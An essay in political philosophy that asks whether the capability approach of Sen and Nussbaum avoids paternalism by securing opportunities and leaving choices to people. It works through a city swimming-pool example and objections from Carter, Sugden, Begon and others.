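# Does promoting capabilities instead of functionings avoid paternalism?

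## Functionings, capabilities and paternalism

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going, and how well a society serves them, by what they are able to do and be. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a lecture in 1979, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Sen thought that judging lives by income or by how satisfied people feel, as rival approaches do, could mislead. People who have long lived with illness or poverty may report that they are content, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains, and income can be a poor guide to how people live. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, cites an analysis of Chilean household data in which income by itself did not significantly predict who fell short in health, schooling or child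 nutrition.

Suppose a city wants to promote swimming. It can build a pool, hire teachers and keep the price low, so that any resident who wants to swim is able to swim. Or it can make residents swim, for example through compulsory lessons and fines for those who stay away. Sen and Nussbaum generally favour the first policy, and they argue that it leaves the choice to each person. Critics still call the approach paternalistic. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "able to swim" means and what counts as paternalism.

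### What people do and what they could do

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as swimming, reading, voting or being well nourished. Functionings need not be good. Robeyns points out that being depressed and belonging to a criminal network are functionings too.

A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. A resident who never goes near the pool still has the capability to swim if she could do it whenever she wanted. A legal right to swim gives her little real opportunity if the nearest water is a day's journey away. Other people's choices can also take an opportunity away. Robeyns, who credits this point to the economist Kaushik Basu, illustrates it with a teenager whose family can afford higher education for only one of its children. He has the capability to go only if none of his older siblings has gone before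 him. Similarly, when two hundred people apply for a swimming course with ten places, each applicant's opportunity depends on who else takes a place.

Taking one opportunity can also mean giving up another, since an hour spent in the pool can't be spent on something else. Sen therefore defines a person's capability set as all the combinations of functionings the person could achieve, from which they choose one.

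His best-known illustration compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. The two may be in the same nutritional state. To see how they differ, suppose that only two things matter, whether someone eats and whether they work that day. That gives four combinations.

| Combination | Open to the person who fasts | Open to the person who starves |
|---|---|---|
| Well nourished and working | Yes | No |
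| Well nourished and resting | Yes | No |
| Hungry and working | Yes | Yes |
| Hungry and resting | Yes | Yes |

Both people spend the day hungry and resting. A survey of functionings would record them identically, although one had four combinations to choose from and the other had two, neither of which included food. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, conclude that describing someone's situation requires at least both the set of combinations they were free to choose from and the one they ended up with. Their own example is a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida, perhaps because he preferred Poland, or perhaps because he could not pay for the trip or get a visa.

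Sen put the idea into mathematical form in 1985. In a slightly simplified notation, let X be the collection of bundles of goods that a person can get hold of. A function c turns each bundle into its useful characteristics, as food yields nutrients and a bicycle yields transport. F is the range of ways in which this particular person could put those characteristics to use. The capability set Q is then

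Q = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }

Q is the set of all combinations of functionings that a person could achieve with the goods within her reach, using them in any way she can manage. A city can enlarge Q by opening a pool, which adds to X, or by teaching her to swim, which adds to F.

Conversion factors are the features of a person, a society or a place that determine how much functioning someone can get from a resource. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to a healthy person who can ride and lives near decent roads, but very little to someone who never learned to ride.

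A capability set with more options is not always better. When a government eradicates malaria, residents lose the option of living in a malarial area, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen counts this as an expansion of their capability because the lives now open to them are better. Comparing capability sets therefore requires a view about which functionings are worth having, and one of the two main objections to the approach starts from this requirement.

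The line between functionings and capabilities also blurs sometimes. Sen allowed that fasting, which he described as "choosing to starve when one does have other options", could count as a "refined" functioning. Having alternatives is part of a refined functioning of this sort, so no government can bring it about by force, which would take those alternatives away. Most functionings do not require alternatives; for example, a child is still swimming even if her teacher ordered her into the pool.

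### Skills and outside conditions

When someone says that a resident "can swim", they may mean that she knows how or that she has somewhere to do it. Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. A basic capability is the innate equipment from which a more developed ability can grow, such as a newborn's potential for language or swimming. An internal capability is a developed ability or trait that is ready for use, such as knowing how to swim. A combined capability is an internal capability together with outside conditions that allow its use. A woman who has learned to swim has the combined capability only if there is a pool she can reach and afford, and no law or custom keeps her out of it.

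Robeyns finds the distinctions useful but thinks the terms are badly chosen. For many writers in the field, a capability is a real opportunity, so a skill that a person has no chance to use does not qualify. She would call internal capabilities "skills, talents, character traits and abilities" and keep the word "capability" for combined capabilities. "Basic capability" is also confusing because Sen uses it differently, to mean the ability to reach the minimum levels of nutrition, shelter and the like that separate people from poverty.

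The confusion over words arises because capability combines two things. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, describes it as a hybrid of an ability inside the person and an opportunity outside, and notes that people can have either without the other. A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal to build with has the ability but lacks the opportunity. So does a fit woman whose country's laws or traditions forbid her to leave the house without a male chaperone. Someone with a yard full of good bricks and no idea how to lay them has the opportunity but lacks the ability, and some people lack both. Brune infers that a theory of justice that promises everyone a minimum of capability needs separate thresholds for ability and opportunity, since a single measure could hide a serious lack of either.

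Much of the later argument depends on this double meaning. A city can provide the outside conditions for swimming even if no resident swims, but residents can learn the skill only by swimming. The other main objection arises because some abilities depend on practice in this way.

### Two meanings of paternalism

Philosophers define paternalism in two main ways, one of which concerns liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will make Y better off or keep Y from harm.

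Compulsory swimming lessons for adults can meet all three conditions. The fine takes away the freedom to stay at home, the residents who object have not agreed to it, and the city's reason is that they might otherwise drown. A rule that forbids swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is present, one of the encyclopedia's own examples, is paternalistic for the same reasons. But if the city requires lessons because weak swimmers endanger their rescuers, it restricts liberty for the sake of others, which is not paternalism. Legislators may have both reasons at once, and the encyclopedia does not settle whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strict.

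The other definition, which Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both hold in some form, says that paternalists put their own judgement in place of another person's about what that person should pursue, or how. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a version of it and finds early forms of both definitions in John Stuart Mill, who objected to interference with a person's "liberty of action" but also distinguished compelling people from reasoning with them. Shiffrin describes the paternalist as trying to "take over or control" someone else's agency. Quong emphasises a negative judgement about the other person's abilities, which he words broadly enough to include doubts about willpower. A city could make such a judgement if it accepted that its residents know swimming would do them good but doubted that they would ever get round to it.

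The two definitions give different answers about policies that leave every option open. If the city pays people to come to the pool because it thinks they neglect their health, nobody loses any liberty. Cholbi would still call the payment paternalistic, because it rests on a low opinion of the residents' judgement and gives them a reason to swim that is unrelated to the reasons they already had. Cholbi would not call a leaflet about how exercise helps the heart paternalistic, because it works through the reader's own reasoning.

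Nudges are harder to classify. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the term, use it for arrangements that steer people's choices without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan automatically and letting them leave when they like. A city could likewise enrol residents in a swimming course and let them opt out. This would leave every resident's capability set unchanged, though its whole purpose would be to change what residents do. Sunstein and Thaler call their programme "libertarian paternalism". So a policy can preserve all of people's options and still face a charge of paternalism in the sense that concerns judgement. Anyone who claims that securing capabilities avoids paternalism therefore needs to specify which sense they mean.

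Calling a policy paternalistic also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Cholbi treats paternalism as a strong objection that comes in degrees and that a large enough benefit can outweigh. For example, someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might insist that she not give them birthday presents. That intrudes on her agency less than disabling the pop-up advertisements on her computer that feed her compulsive spending.

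### Voluntary and involuntary choices

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished soft paternalism, which overrides only choices that are not voluntary, from hard paternalism, which may also override voluntary ones. In the standard example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and the people nearby cannot warn him because they do not speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him even then.

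Much of what a city might do about swimming is soft paternalism by this test. A soft paternalist can justify a lifeguard stopping a visitor from wading into a current she has not noticed, but not holding her back once she understands the danger. If an adult knows that she might drown one day and still does not care to learn to swim, her choice seems voluntary, so forcing her into lessons for her own good takes hard paternalism. The approach's critics and defenders have most to argue about in cases like this. Mill put the burden of justification on anyone who wants to override a sane adult's choice for the adult's own good, but with a child he put it on those who object.

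### Paternalism and perfectionism

Perfectionism is the practice of basing policy on a particular view of what makes a life good, whether or not anyone is interfered with. Suppose the city pays for a pool and refuses to pay for a games arcade because it believes a trained body belongs to the best kind of human life. That is a perfectionist reason, even if no resident ever has to swim. The beach rule is paternalistic without being perfectionist. It stops people from doing what they want, but it assumes only that drowning is bad for the person who drowns. Paternalism and perfectionism are easiest to tell apart on the liberty definition of paternalism. But if the city also chose the pool because it expected residents to spend the money badly themselves, it would be making the kind of negative judgement that Quong has in mind.

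Critics have accused the capability approach of both perfectionism and paternalism. Nussbaum's early work is clearly open to the first charge, since it set out what she called a "thick vague conception" of the good. Brune notes that she has since moved to a political liberalism modelled on that of John Rawls, which tries to avoid basing the state on any one account of how to live. Robeyns denies that the approach is strongly perfectionist, because it is concerned with whether people have the same valuable options to begin with, though critics can still object to the word "valuable". On paternalism, Basu and López-Calva present Ronald Dworkin's rival proposal, equality of resources, as a way to remove a "paternalistic" bias from the capabilities view and make people responsible for their own plans.

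Capability theorists prefer promoting capabilities to promoting functionings mainly in response to the charge of paternalism. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) states that a capability theory calls for paternalist government action to the extent that it requires promoting specific functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. Capability theorists have answered that they would promote functionings only in exceptional cases, but Claassen doubts that these cases would remain exceptional.

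## The case that promoting capabilities leaves the choice to the person

Claassen calls it "the standard move" to reply that policy should secure capabilities and leave functionings to choice. Nussbaum (2011) says in *Creating Capabilities* that societies should give people a set of opportunities they may or may not act on, and that "the choice is theirs". She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities, because people who are able to be healthy can still decide to live unhealthily.

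Promoting capabilities instead of functionings still requires governments to do a great deal, because a legal right alone may give people no real opportunity. Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) gives the example of women who are entitled to vote but risk violence if they leave the house. They are able to vote only once somebody has dealt with the threat. Promoting capabilities rules out only the further step of making them vote.

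### How Nussbaum's reason changed

Nussbaum has treated capability as the goal of politics since the 1980s, but her reason for it has changed. *Nature, Function, and Capability* (1988) took the idea from Aristotle. On this account, a lawgiver should give each person the conditions in which a good human life "can be chosen and lived", which requires "a rather substantial account of the human good". Nussbaum contrasted this with John Rawls, who wanted to rely only on a thin list of goods, such as liberty and wealth, that people would want whatever their plans. Aristotle would have objected that wealth is a tool and that too much of it can get in the way of living well, so a government has to know what a good life consists of before it can decide how much wealth to hand out. *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990) argued that political institutions should develop citizens' capabilities and give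 everyone the circumstances they need to function well.

In *Capabilities for All*, Begon (2017) recounts that some critics of this early theory accused Nussbaum of imposing her own idea of flourishing on everybody. Others argued that if she knew what flourishing was, she should care whether people actually flourished, not just whether they could. In response to the first criticism, Nussbaum moved to political liberalism. By *Women and Human Development* (2000) she was anxious to avoid "being dictatorial about the good", although she still thought that the functionings behind her list mattered in any human life. The list has ten entries, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's political and material environment, and she holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each.

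Nussbaum sets out the new reason most fully in her 2003 article. Her example is the American Amish, who believe that taking part in politics is wrong but accept that citizens should have the right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their faith, while a right to vote lets them abstain. Nussbaum criticises John Stuart Mill and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for holding that autonomy is good for people in general, because this implies that the lives of people in authoritarian religions are worth less. She would ask such citizens only to accept, for political purposes, a short list of opportunities for everyone. They need not use those opportunities or admire people who do. A woman who thinks women should live in seclusion could accept the list and use very little of it. Nussbaum's condition is that people who live this way keep certain basic opportunities and the option to leave.

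*Frontiers of Justice* (2006) extended the theory to people with disabilities and to animals. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) based the ten entitlements on dignity, and in *Creating Capabilities* she again asked citizens to accept them for political purposes only.

The change lets more people accept the standard argument. Someone who rejects Nussbaum's account of flourishing had little reason to accept the early version, but can accept the later one out of respect for fellow citizens who disagree. The two versions still overlap somewhat, because *Creating Capabilities* also states that freedom has intrinsic value, and an Amish reader might well ask how that differs from what Mill and Raz believed. Presumably Nussbaum means that freedom has this value in dealings between governments and citizens, and leaves open how much freedom a good life needs.

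### Sen's version

Sen relies much more openly on the value of freedom. For him, a person's capability is her freedom to choose among lives she has reason to value, and that freedom matters in itself, whichever life she picks. The phrase "reason to value" limits which lives count, and the economist Robert Sugden has objected that using it encourages others to judge people's reasons. Sen needs some such limit because he doesn't judge a capability set by the number of options in it.

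Sen has always declined to draw up a list like Nussbaum's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a philosopher's list would pre-empt democracy and leave out values that people may come to hold later, so the people concerned should select and weigh capabilities through public discussion. They can agree on how to rank some options without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four will still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two units of literacy and one of health. In units of health, these packages are worth 2.5 and 2 to the person who values literacy most, and 2.2 and 1.4 to the person who values it least.

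Nussbaum thinks Sen leaves too much open. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are inherently unjust, such as a man's freedom to rape his wife without punishment. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself but that people can use it badly, much as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum finds it absurd to call the freedom to put up a sign saying "No Blacks here" good in itself. She also argues that anyone who cares about pluralism already has a short list of capabilities to protect, because pluralism needs firm guarantees of free speech, association and religion.

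Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that most readers have overestimated the importance of capability in Sen's thought. Their title comes from a recorded conversation in which Sen himself insisted that he was not a capability theorist. In the lecture that introduced capability, he mainly argued that the utilitarian and Rawlsian accounts of equality were inadequate, and he noted that this argument would stand even if nobody accepted his alternative. Baujard and Gilardone conclude that he used capability to open a debate, and that his real contribution is the idea that people should reason together about what counts as an advantage. They imagine an official whose list of advantages includes having a job but not caring for a sick mother. Policy based on that list would push people towards jobs whatever they themselves thought, which is paternalistic. It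 would not be paternalistic if those people had helped draw up the list. An expert who imposed capability itself as the measure would make the same mistake as the official.

If Baujard and Gilardone are right, Sen's defence against the charge of paternalism depends mainly on who makes the decision, and much less on the distinction between capabilities and functionings. Their reading is open to dispute, since *The Idea of Justice* (2009) still describes a "change of focus" towards capability, and they admit that Sen's writings are confusing on the point. Participation is also a weaker protection than they suggest, because a daughter who argues for supporting carers and loses the vote gets the same policy the official would have chosen for her.

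### The argument in steps

The standard move can take the form of five premises and a conclusion. Under most of the premises stands the objection that denies it.

1. A government that promotes an activity for people's own good treats them paternalistically if, and only if, it makes them take part or puts its own judgement about how to live in place of theirs.
2. People who have a capability decide for themselves whether to use it.
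   - Critics deny this for benefits such as a malaria-free town, which residents receive whether or not they choose it.
3. A government can give people a capability without making them exercise it.
   - Critics deny this for capabilities that people acquire or keep only through practice.
4. A government can choose which capabilities to secure without putting its own judgement about how to live in place of people's own.
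   - Critics deny this on the ground that any selection already judges for people.
5. A government should not treat competent adults paternalistically.
   - Those who would compel adults to practise for their own good deny this, at least in some cases.
6. Therefore, when a government promotes an activity for the good of competent adults, it should secure the capability and leave its use to them.

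The opening premise covers both definitions of paternalism, restricting people's liberty and substituting one's own judgement for theirs. The standard argument for promoting capabilities works better for liberty than for judgement. If a city builds a pool, it is easy to check that residents are free not to use it. It is harder to tell whether the city has substituted its judgement for theirs, since someone had to decide to fund swimming rather than chess.

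The argument also works better against compulsion than against encouragement. A defender of the standard move who agrees with Cholbi that paying residents to swim is paternalistic should oppose the payments as well as the fines.

### Satisfying preferences and requiring functionings

Sen and Nussbaum reject the idea that a government should avoid judging for people by giving them whatever they say they want, because people's wants adapt to what they can expect to get. A government guided by how satisfied people are would do the least for those with the lowest expectations. In 1985 Sen wrote of beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their situation. Nussbaum makes the same point about women whose preferences have adjusted to second-class status.

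Promoting capabilities seems to avoid paternalism without assuming that people who are content lack nothing. If a woman says she has no use for reading, the city can still open a free class near her home, at an hour when she could go, and let her decide whether to attend.

Course notes from Pomona College argue that by leaving functioning to individual choice, Nussbaum may undercut her own objection to subjective measures of welfare. If hardship has taught the woman not to want to read, it may also lead her to turn down the class. According to Begon, Nussbaum assumes that people will come to value things like literacy and free speech once they experience them. That is plausible for literacy, but the woman gets the experience only if she takes the class. The offer might still change her mind, since her preferences adapted to a life without such a class. How well the standard move deals with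 adapted preferences depends heavily on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

The other rival to promoting capabilities is to make people do what is good for them. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has defended this for health, arguing that government should use its power to get people to live healthily. Sen and Nussbaum disagree because they value choice highly, although Nussbaum has at times made exceptions for health, dignity and capabilities that people want to sign away permanently.

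Voting gives defenders of promoting capabilities a good argument against compulsion. Citizens who want to vote can do so whether voting is optional or compulsory, but compulsion would make the Amish act against their faith. Compulsion could do better only for people who would benefit from voting and would not otherwise do it. Arneson's side must show that there are enough such people and that the benefit to them justifies overriding everyone else who objects.

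### Opportunities that nobody uses

If swimming is what benefits people, a pool they never use seems to do them no good. Critics have raised this objection to Nussbaum's focus on capabilities, and she accepts part of it. She writes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept all their lives and never used them. In *Women and Human Development* she had already said that we could hardly applaud a life without any functioning, however many opportunities it contained.

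But Nussbaum thinks options also have value of their own. She contrasts her view with a tradition in economics that values a set of options by the best use someone can make of it. Suppose a resident has a pool and a library nearby and would always choose the library. If the pool closes, she loses nothing by the economists' measure, but Nussbaum would say she has lost an area of freedom, even if she never notices. Both functionings and capabilities therefore matter, but a government owes adults only the opportunity, because what they do with it is up to them.

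People who sleep all their lives are an extreme case. A more realistic one is a country where everyone has the right to vote but hardly anyone does. Nussbaum's reply doesn't justify forcing people to vote, but it doesn't require the government to call the result a success either. Low turnout could mean that citizens are content to leave politics to others, but it could also mean that many lack the capability to vote because they face threats, live too far from a polling station or don't know how to register.

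### When a capability theory may aim at functionings

Nussbaum presents the priority of choice over achievement as an essential part of the capability approach. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, denies that this priority is essential. She points out that all capability theorists already aim at functionings for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, since letting people choose makes sense only if they are able to choose. She gives two reasons for sometimes doing the same with competent adults. First, adults often choose badly in systematic ways, on impulse or out of habit, and unintentionally harm their own interests. Second, a generous welfare state may ask its beneficiaries to learn to read, or to speak a language that lets them get a job, so that they contribute their fair share.

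In her later book, Robeyns adds cases where one person's capability depends on what other people do. A child is safe from measles or polio only if enough other parents have their children vaccinated. She also warns that a state that requires people to learn the language must distinguish those who could learn it but don't from those who can't.

Most of these cases are compatible with the standard move. Infants are not competent adults, and rules that protect other people's children or share the costs of welfare fairly are not meant to benefit the person who has to obey them. Only the point about bad choices supports paternalism towards adults, and Robeyns uses it cautiously. She holds that a capability theory can consistently either protect adults from their own irrationality or let them make their own mistakes. If an impulsive choice isn't voluntary, intervening is only soft paternalism,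 which many opponents of hard paternalism accept.

Researchers often look at functionings for the more practical reason that they can observe them. Because so many people in the Indian state of Gujarat vote, Nussbaum herself infers that they are able to. Robeyns suggests treating a gap in functionings between groups as a gap in capabilities, unless there is a plausible reason why the groups would choose differently. If girls in one district swim far less than boys, the city should first find out whether something is keeping them away, such as the changing rooms, the opening hours or their families. It can act on what it finds without making any girl swim.

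## The objection that choosing which capabilities to promote already judges for people

A resident who dislikes water can ignore the city's new pool, but she still helps pay for it, and the money could have gone to a chess hall that she would have used every week. Somebody else has decided that being able to swim matters more than being able to play chess. Critics who doubt that promoting capabilities avoids paternalism think her choice about whether to swim comes too late, because other people have already decided which opportunities count.

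The pool takes nothing away from her except the tax that any public spending requires, so the objection must be that the city has substituted its judgement for hers.

### Particular freedoms and freedom as such

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) argues that capability theorists have given different and sometimes incompatible accounts of how the value of capabilities relates to the value of functionings. He examines three and finds some paternalism in each. According to Begon, who discusses them as readings of Nussbaum, the third is the least paternalistic. On this account, "certain specific capabilities" matter, rather than capability as such. But to specify those capabilities, a theorist must first have a list of functionings, and so must judge which activities are worth doing before anyone gets to choose.

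Carter thinks capability theorists move between the accounts, emphasising capabilities to avoid paternalism and functionings to avoid fetishism. Fetishism means treating something as valuable in itself when it matters only for what it does for people. Sen accused Rawls of it for measuring how well off people are by the goods they hold, when a good such as a bicycle matters because of the mobility it gives.

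Critics can make the same accusation against capabilities. If mobility matters because people actually travel, an opportunity to travel that nobody ever takes seems to have little value. A theorist who worries about this will start to care whether people travel, and will then have a reason to push them to do so. Nussbaum leaves the choice to each person but sees little point in capabilities that nobody ever uses.

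Sen's refined functionings can ease the tension by making freedom part of the functioning, so that no government can force it on anyone. Ostapiuk (2024), in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach*, quotes Carter's remark that the freedom to choose whether to eat is "a constitutive part of the practice of fasting". But this protects people only after someone has decided which functionings are valuable, for example that fasting belongs on the list and competitive eating does not.

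Carter therefore proposes a fourth account, on which freedom has what he calls "non-specific" value, meaning that it is valuable no matter what people are free to do. As Begon reports the argument, treating people as ends in themselves means valuing their freedom without first looking at what they will choose. So a government should, as far as possible, give people cash and let them decide which capabilities to buy.

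Suppose a woman can't walk and an operation would restore her basic mobility. A capability theorist with a list would pay for the operation. On the fourth account it would be better to give her the money, which she could spend on the operation, on taxis or on something unrelated to mobility. Carter also wants more attention given to "freedoms-to-dysfunction", his term for the freedom to live in ways that most people would consider bad for you.

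In Carter's view, only the fourth account removes all paternalism, and any reasons for rejecting it must come from outside the capability approach. This is true of Sen's formal definition, in which the capability set specifies what a person can achieve but doesn't specify which achievements are worth having. It is less clearly true of how Sen uses the idea, because when he counts the eradication of malaria as an expansion of capability, he is already comparing the lives open to people by how good those lives are. Philosophers also disagree about whether the fourth account departs from the capability approach. Begon notes that Philip Pettit had interpreted the freedom in Sen's approach as valuable independently of its content, while Carter says capability theorists deny that freedom has this kind of value.

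Whether it is paternalistic to pay for a woman's operation but refuse her the cash depends on the officials' reason. If they expect her to waste the money, they are substituting their judgement about her life for hers. But they might instead think that citizens owe each other help with walking but not holidays. That is a judgement about what taxpayers should fund, not about how well she manages her affairs. She could still complain, perhaps rightly, that other people's ranking of needs determines what she gets, but it is hard to call the officials paternalistic when they have no view about what is good for her.

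### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen's phrase "reason to value" implies that what people have reason to value can differ from what they do value, and Sugden objects that outsiders could use this difference to discount people's own values. Suppose a retired man wants to spend his afternoons betting on horses. A betting shop near his home would give him more opportunity to live as he wants, but an official who thinks he has no good reason to bet could say that the shop adds nothing to his capability. As Ostapiuk puts it, Sugden is asking who gets to decide which desires are rational. Sugden fears that experts, philosophers or administrators will decide, and that they will end up restricting liberty. He holds that more opportunity is in everyone's interest, whatever they turn out to want.

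Sen can't simply drop the word "reason", because his argument about adapted preferences requires some way to say that deprived people's wants are a poor guide to their well-being. But it is hard to say this about an overworked servant without also allowing officials to say it about the man who bets.

Ostapiuk takes three interpretations of Sen's phrase from the philosophers Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko:

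- On the "procedural autonomy" interpretation, each person decides what he or she values. The betting shop counts because the man wants it.
- On the "process" interpretation, what counts is what people would value after reflection or public discussion. The shop counts if the man's enthusiasm would survive that.
- On the "perfectionist" interpretation, people have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable. The shop counts only if betting is a good way to spend a retirement, whatever the man thinks.

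Sugden's objection clearly holds against the perfectionist interpretation but not against the one based on procedural autonomy. Ostapiuk presents Sen as preferring the procedural interpretation. Sen has replied to Sugden that he has never proposed a definite list of functionings, so he has no fixed picture of the good life to impose. He adds that he is concerned with capabilities, so people remain free to choose their own path.

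Sen's other work supports him to some extent. He distinguishes the freedom to be well off from "agency freedom", the freedom to pursue whatever goals a person thinks important, including goals that leave her worse off. He gives the example of an unconscious patient who would have preferred a treatment that the doctor considers less likely to succeed. Sen thinks that following her preference preserves her liberty, even though she can't choose at the time. This position is hard to reconcile with wanting experts to overrule people's values.

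But the reply doesn't go far enough. Ostapiuk points out that Sen still writes about "valuable functionings", and so needs a way to tell which ones are valuable. Sen's answer is public reasoning, in which people examine their values together and give less weight to those that don't survive scrutiny. This moves the power to discount a person's values from experts to fellow citizens. The man who bets can now argue his case, but his neighbours may be no more sympathetic than the officials.

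Public reasoning also may not solve the problem that led Sen to appeal to reason, because women who have learned to expect little may still expect little in a village meeting. Hearing from women who live differently could change their minds, but a vote could just as easily give their old expectations new authority. People like the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics, would leave the discussion to others.

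Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that Sen's procedure isn't neutral. Sen wants deliberation to determine what is valuable, but he assumes in advance that deliberation itself is valuable. Jansson concludes that Sen can't avoid perfectionism. Sen does seem committed to the value of deliberation, but that might not amount to much perfectionism. Chess players can draw lots to decide who plays white without thinking that drawing lots enriches their lives. Similarly, citizens can accept public discussion as a fair way to decide what to fund, even though some may find it tedious.

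Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, concludes that Sugden is right on a narrow reading of Sen and less convincing on a broad one. On the narrow reading, Sen himself would complain that the approach leaves too little room for liberty. Sugden had also cited Nussbaum as evidence. Qizilbash replies that she follows Mill in letting people act on any desires that don't lead them to harm others, and that this weakens the objection in her case. This reply addresses what people do with the capabilities on her list, but it is a weaker answer to someone who objects to what the list contains.

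### Opportunities that are no use to the person

The political theorist Eric Nelson objects that Nussbaum's list is not neutral between ways of life, since a man who thinks sex is sinful may have to help pay for "somebody else's Viagra". This objection concerns perfectionism rather than paternalism, because the man resents public support for a view of the good life that he rejects, and nobody is overriding his judgement for his own good.

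Begon thinks Nussbaum can answer Nelson. People who see no value in an activity for themselves can still accept that it matters in other lives and agree that everyone should have the opportunity to do it. The harder cases are people who are unable to do something on the list and don't feel their lives lack anything.

Nussbaum includes "opportunities for sexual satisfaction" under bodily integrity. A celibate monk has such opportunities and turns them down. An asexual woman, by contrast, feels no sexual desire. She may be able to have sex, perhaps for a partner's sake, but Begon argues that she can't get from it the satisfaction that is the reason it's on the list. Since a capability is a real opportunity, a government that promises her this one promises something she cannot have.

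Arneson had already objected that the capability approach requires society to provide help that recipients may not see as a benefit. Begon doesn't rely on that objection. An opportunity can be worth securing for someone who doesn't value it, since it would be unjust to deny a person the vote even if she had no wish to use it. The asexual woman's case is different because the opportunity is out of her reach.

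Asexuality is also a problem for Nussbaum's hope that citizens with different beliefs will come to agree on the list. She doesn't need them to agree now, because she expects people to value the listed functionings once they have experienced them. But an asexual woman cannot have the relevant experience while she remains asexual. Nussbaum could take sexual satisfaction off the list, but that would let down the many people for whom it is important. Or she could leave asexual people out of the agreement, which would conflict with the theory's aim of including everyone.

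Suppose doctors discovered a treatment that produced sexual desire. The government could offer it to everyone and let any asexual person decline, which would fully satisfy the standard move of promoting capabilities instead of functionings. Begon has no objection to offering the treatment, which some people might welcome. She objects to justifying the offer by claiming that a dignified human life requires the opportunity for sexual satisfaction, because that claim insults asexual people even if they can refuse. Nussbaum calls this kind of wrong "expressive subordination", which means publicly ranking some people beneath others. If Begon is right, a policy can leave the choice entirely to each person and still wrong some of them because of the reason given for it.

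### Control over parts of life

Begon's solution is to redefine capabilities as opportunities to control certain central domains of life. Citizens would ask which parts of their lives people should be able to control, and would no longer have to agree on which functionings a dignified life requires. A religious conservative and an enthusiast for free love disagree about sex, but both might want a say over their own sexual lives, and so might an asexual person.

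Begon's proposal changes what governments should provide. Take Nussbaum's capability to use the senses. If this includes the ability to hear, a deaf man lacks part of it, and the obvious remedy is a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. If he turns it down, the government seems to have done its duty. If the capability is instead control over his sensory experience, he could ask for the implant, but he could also refuse it and still claim an education in a suitable language, interpreters and traffic signals he can see. Begon would also have the government protect his control over other areas of life, such as work or politics, where poor provision for deaf people might shut him out.

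Choosing the domains still involves a judgement about what matters. Begon concedes that we can identify the important domains only by thinking of the valuable things people might do in them. For example, control over sexual expression matters because it makes valuable ways of living possible. She replies that a domain can contain many functionings, including unusual ones, and that people with varied needs and experiences should help define and revise it. On this view, nobody has to accept that every good life includes hearing or sex.

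This is an improvement, because people who disagree about how to live can often agree about which decisions should be their own. But some people still depend on others' judgement. Claassen and the philosopher Marcus Düwell imagine a "Humourless Warrior", who has no capacity for humour and likes using force. Begon would let him fight willing opponents, and might support tax breaks for martial arts clubs if fighting counts as recreation. She doubts, however, that people would ever agree that control over aggression is important for its own sake. What the warrior gets therefore depends on whether his interests fit a category that other people recognise.

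Someone must also decide how much control in each domain is enough. Begon says that a right to choose between healthcare options is not a right to the same amount in cash to spend on a Stradivarius. But playing the violin seems to belong under imagination or play, which are both on Nussbaum's list. If those are domains of control, only a limit on how much society should spend on one person's music can exclude the Stradivarius, and the idea of control doesn't supply that limit.

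Some people will reject the proposal because it gives too much weight to choice. A religious conservative, for example, may think that sexual decisions should not be open to choice in this way. Begon answers that a liberal theory has to assume that autonomy is valuable, and that people may use their control to choose a life with little choice in it. She also accepts that adults could use their control over their health to have a healthy limb removed, and she counts this as a merit of her view, though many readers will disagree. Anyone who would forbid the amputation for the patient's own good, even after confirming that the decision was voluntary, accepts some hard paternalism and so has less reason to object to Nussbaum's list as paternalistic.

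### What it costs to avoid judging

If a government tried to avoid all these judgements by counting every option equally, it would have to count trivial options as much as important ones. Suppose a town's only midwife retires in the same week that its supermarket adds forty breakfast cereals. By this count, the residents now have more freedom than before. Nussbaum complained that Sen's praise of freedom covered trivial freedoms along with important ones, and her complaint applies with more force to a theory that gives both equal weight.

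A defender of freedom as such might count forty cereals as one option, since all of them are cereal for breakfast. That is sensible, but it requires a standard for when two options differ enough to count separately. The obvious standard is how much the difference matters in people's lives, which brings back the judgement that the theory was supposed to avoid. AI researchers who try to measure human power without assuming particular goals face a similar difficulty.

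More plausibly, freedom as such is one value among several. The town could then prefer the midwife because of what she does for mothers and babies, and still place a little value on the cereals. But somebody has to choose the other values and their weights. A theory can avoid that choice only by giving all the weight to freedom as such, and then it cannot explain well why the midwife matters more.

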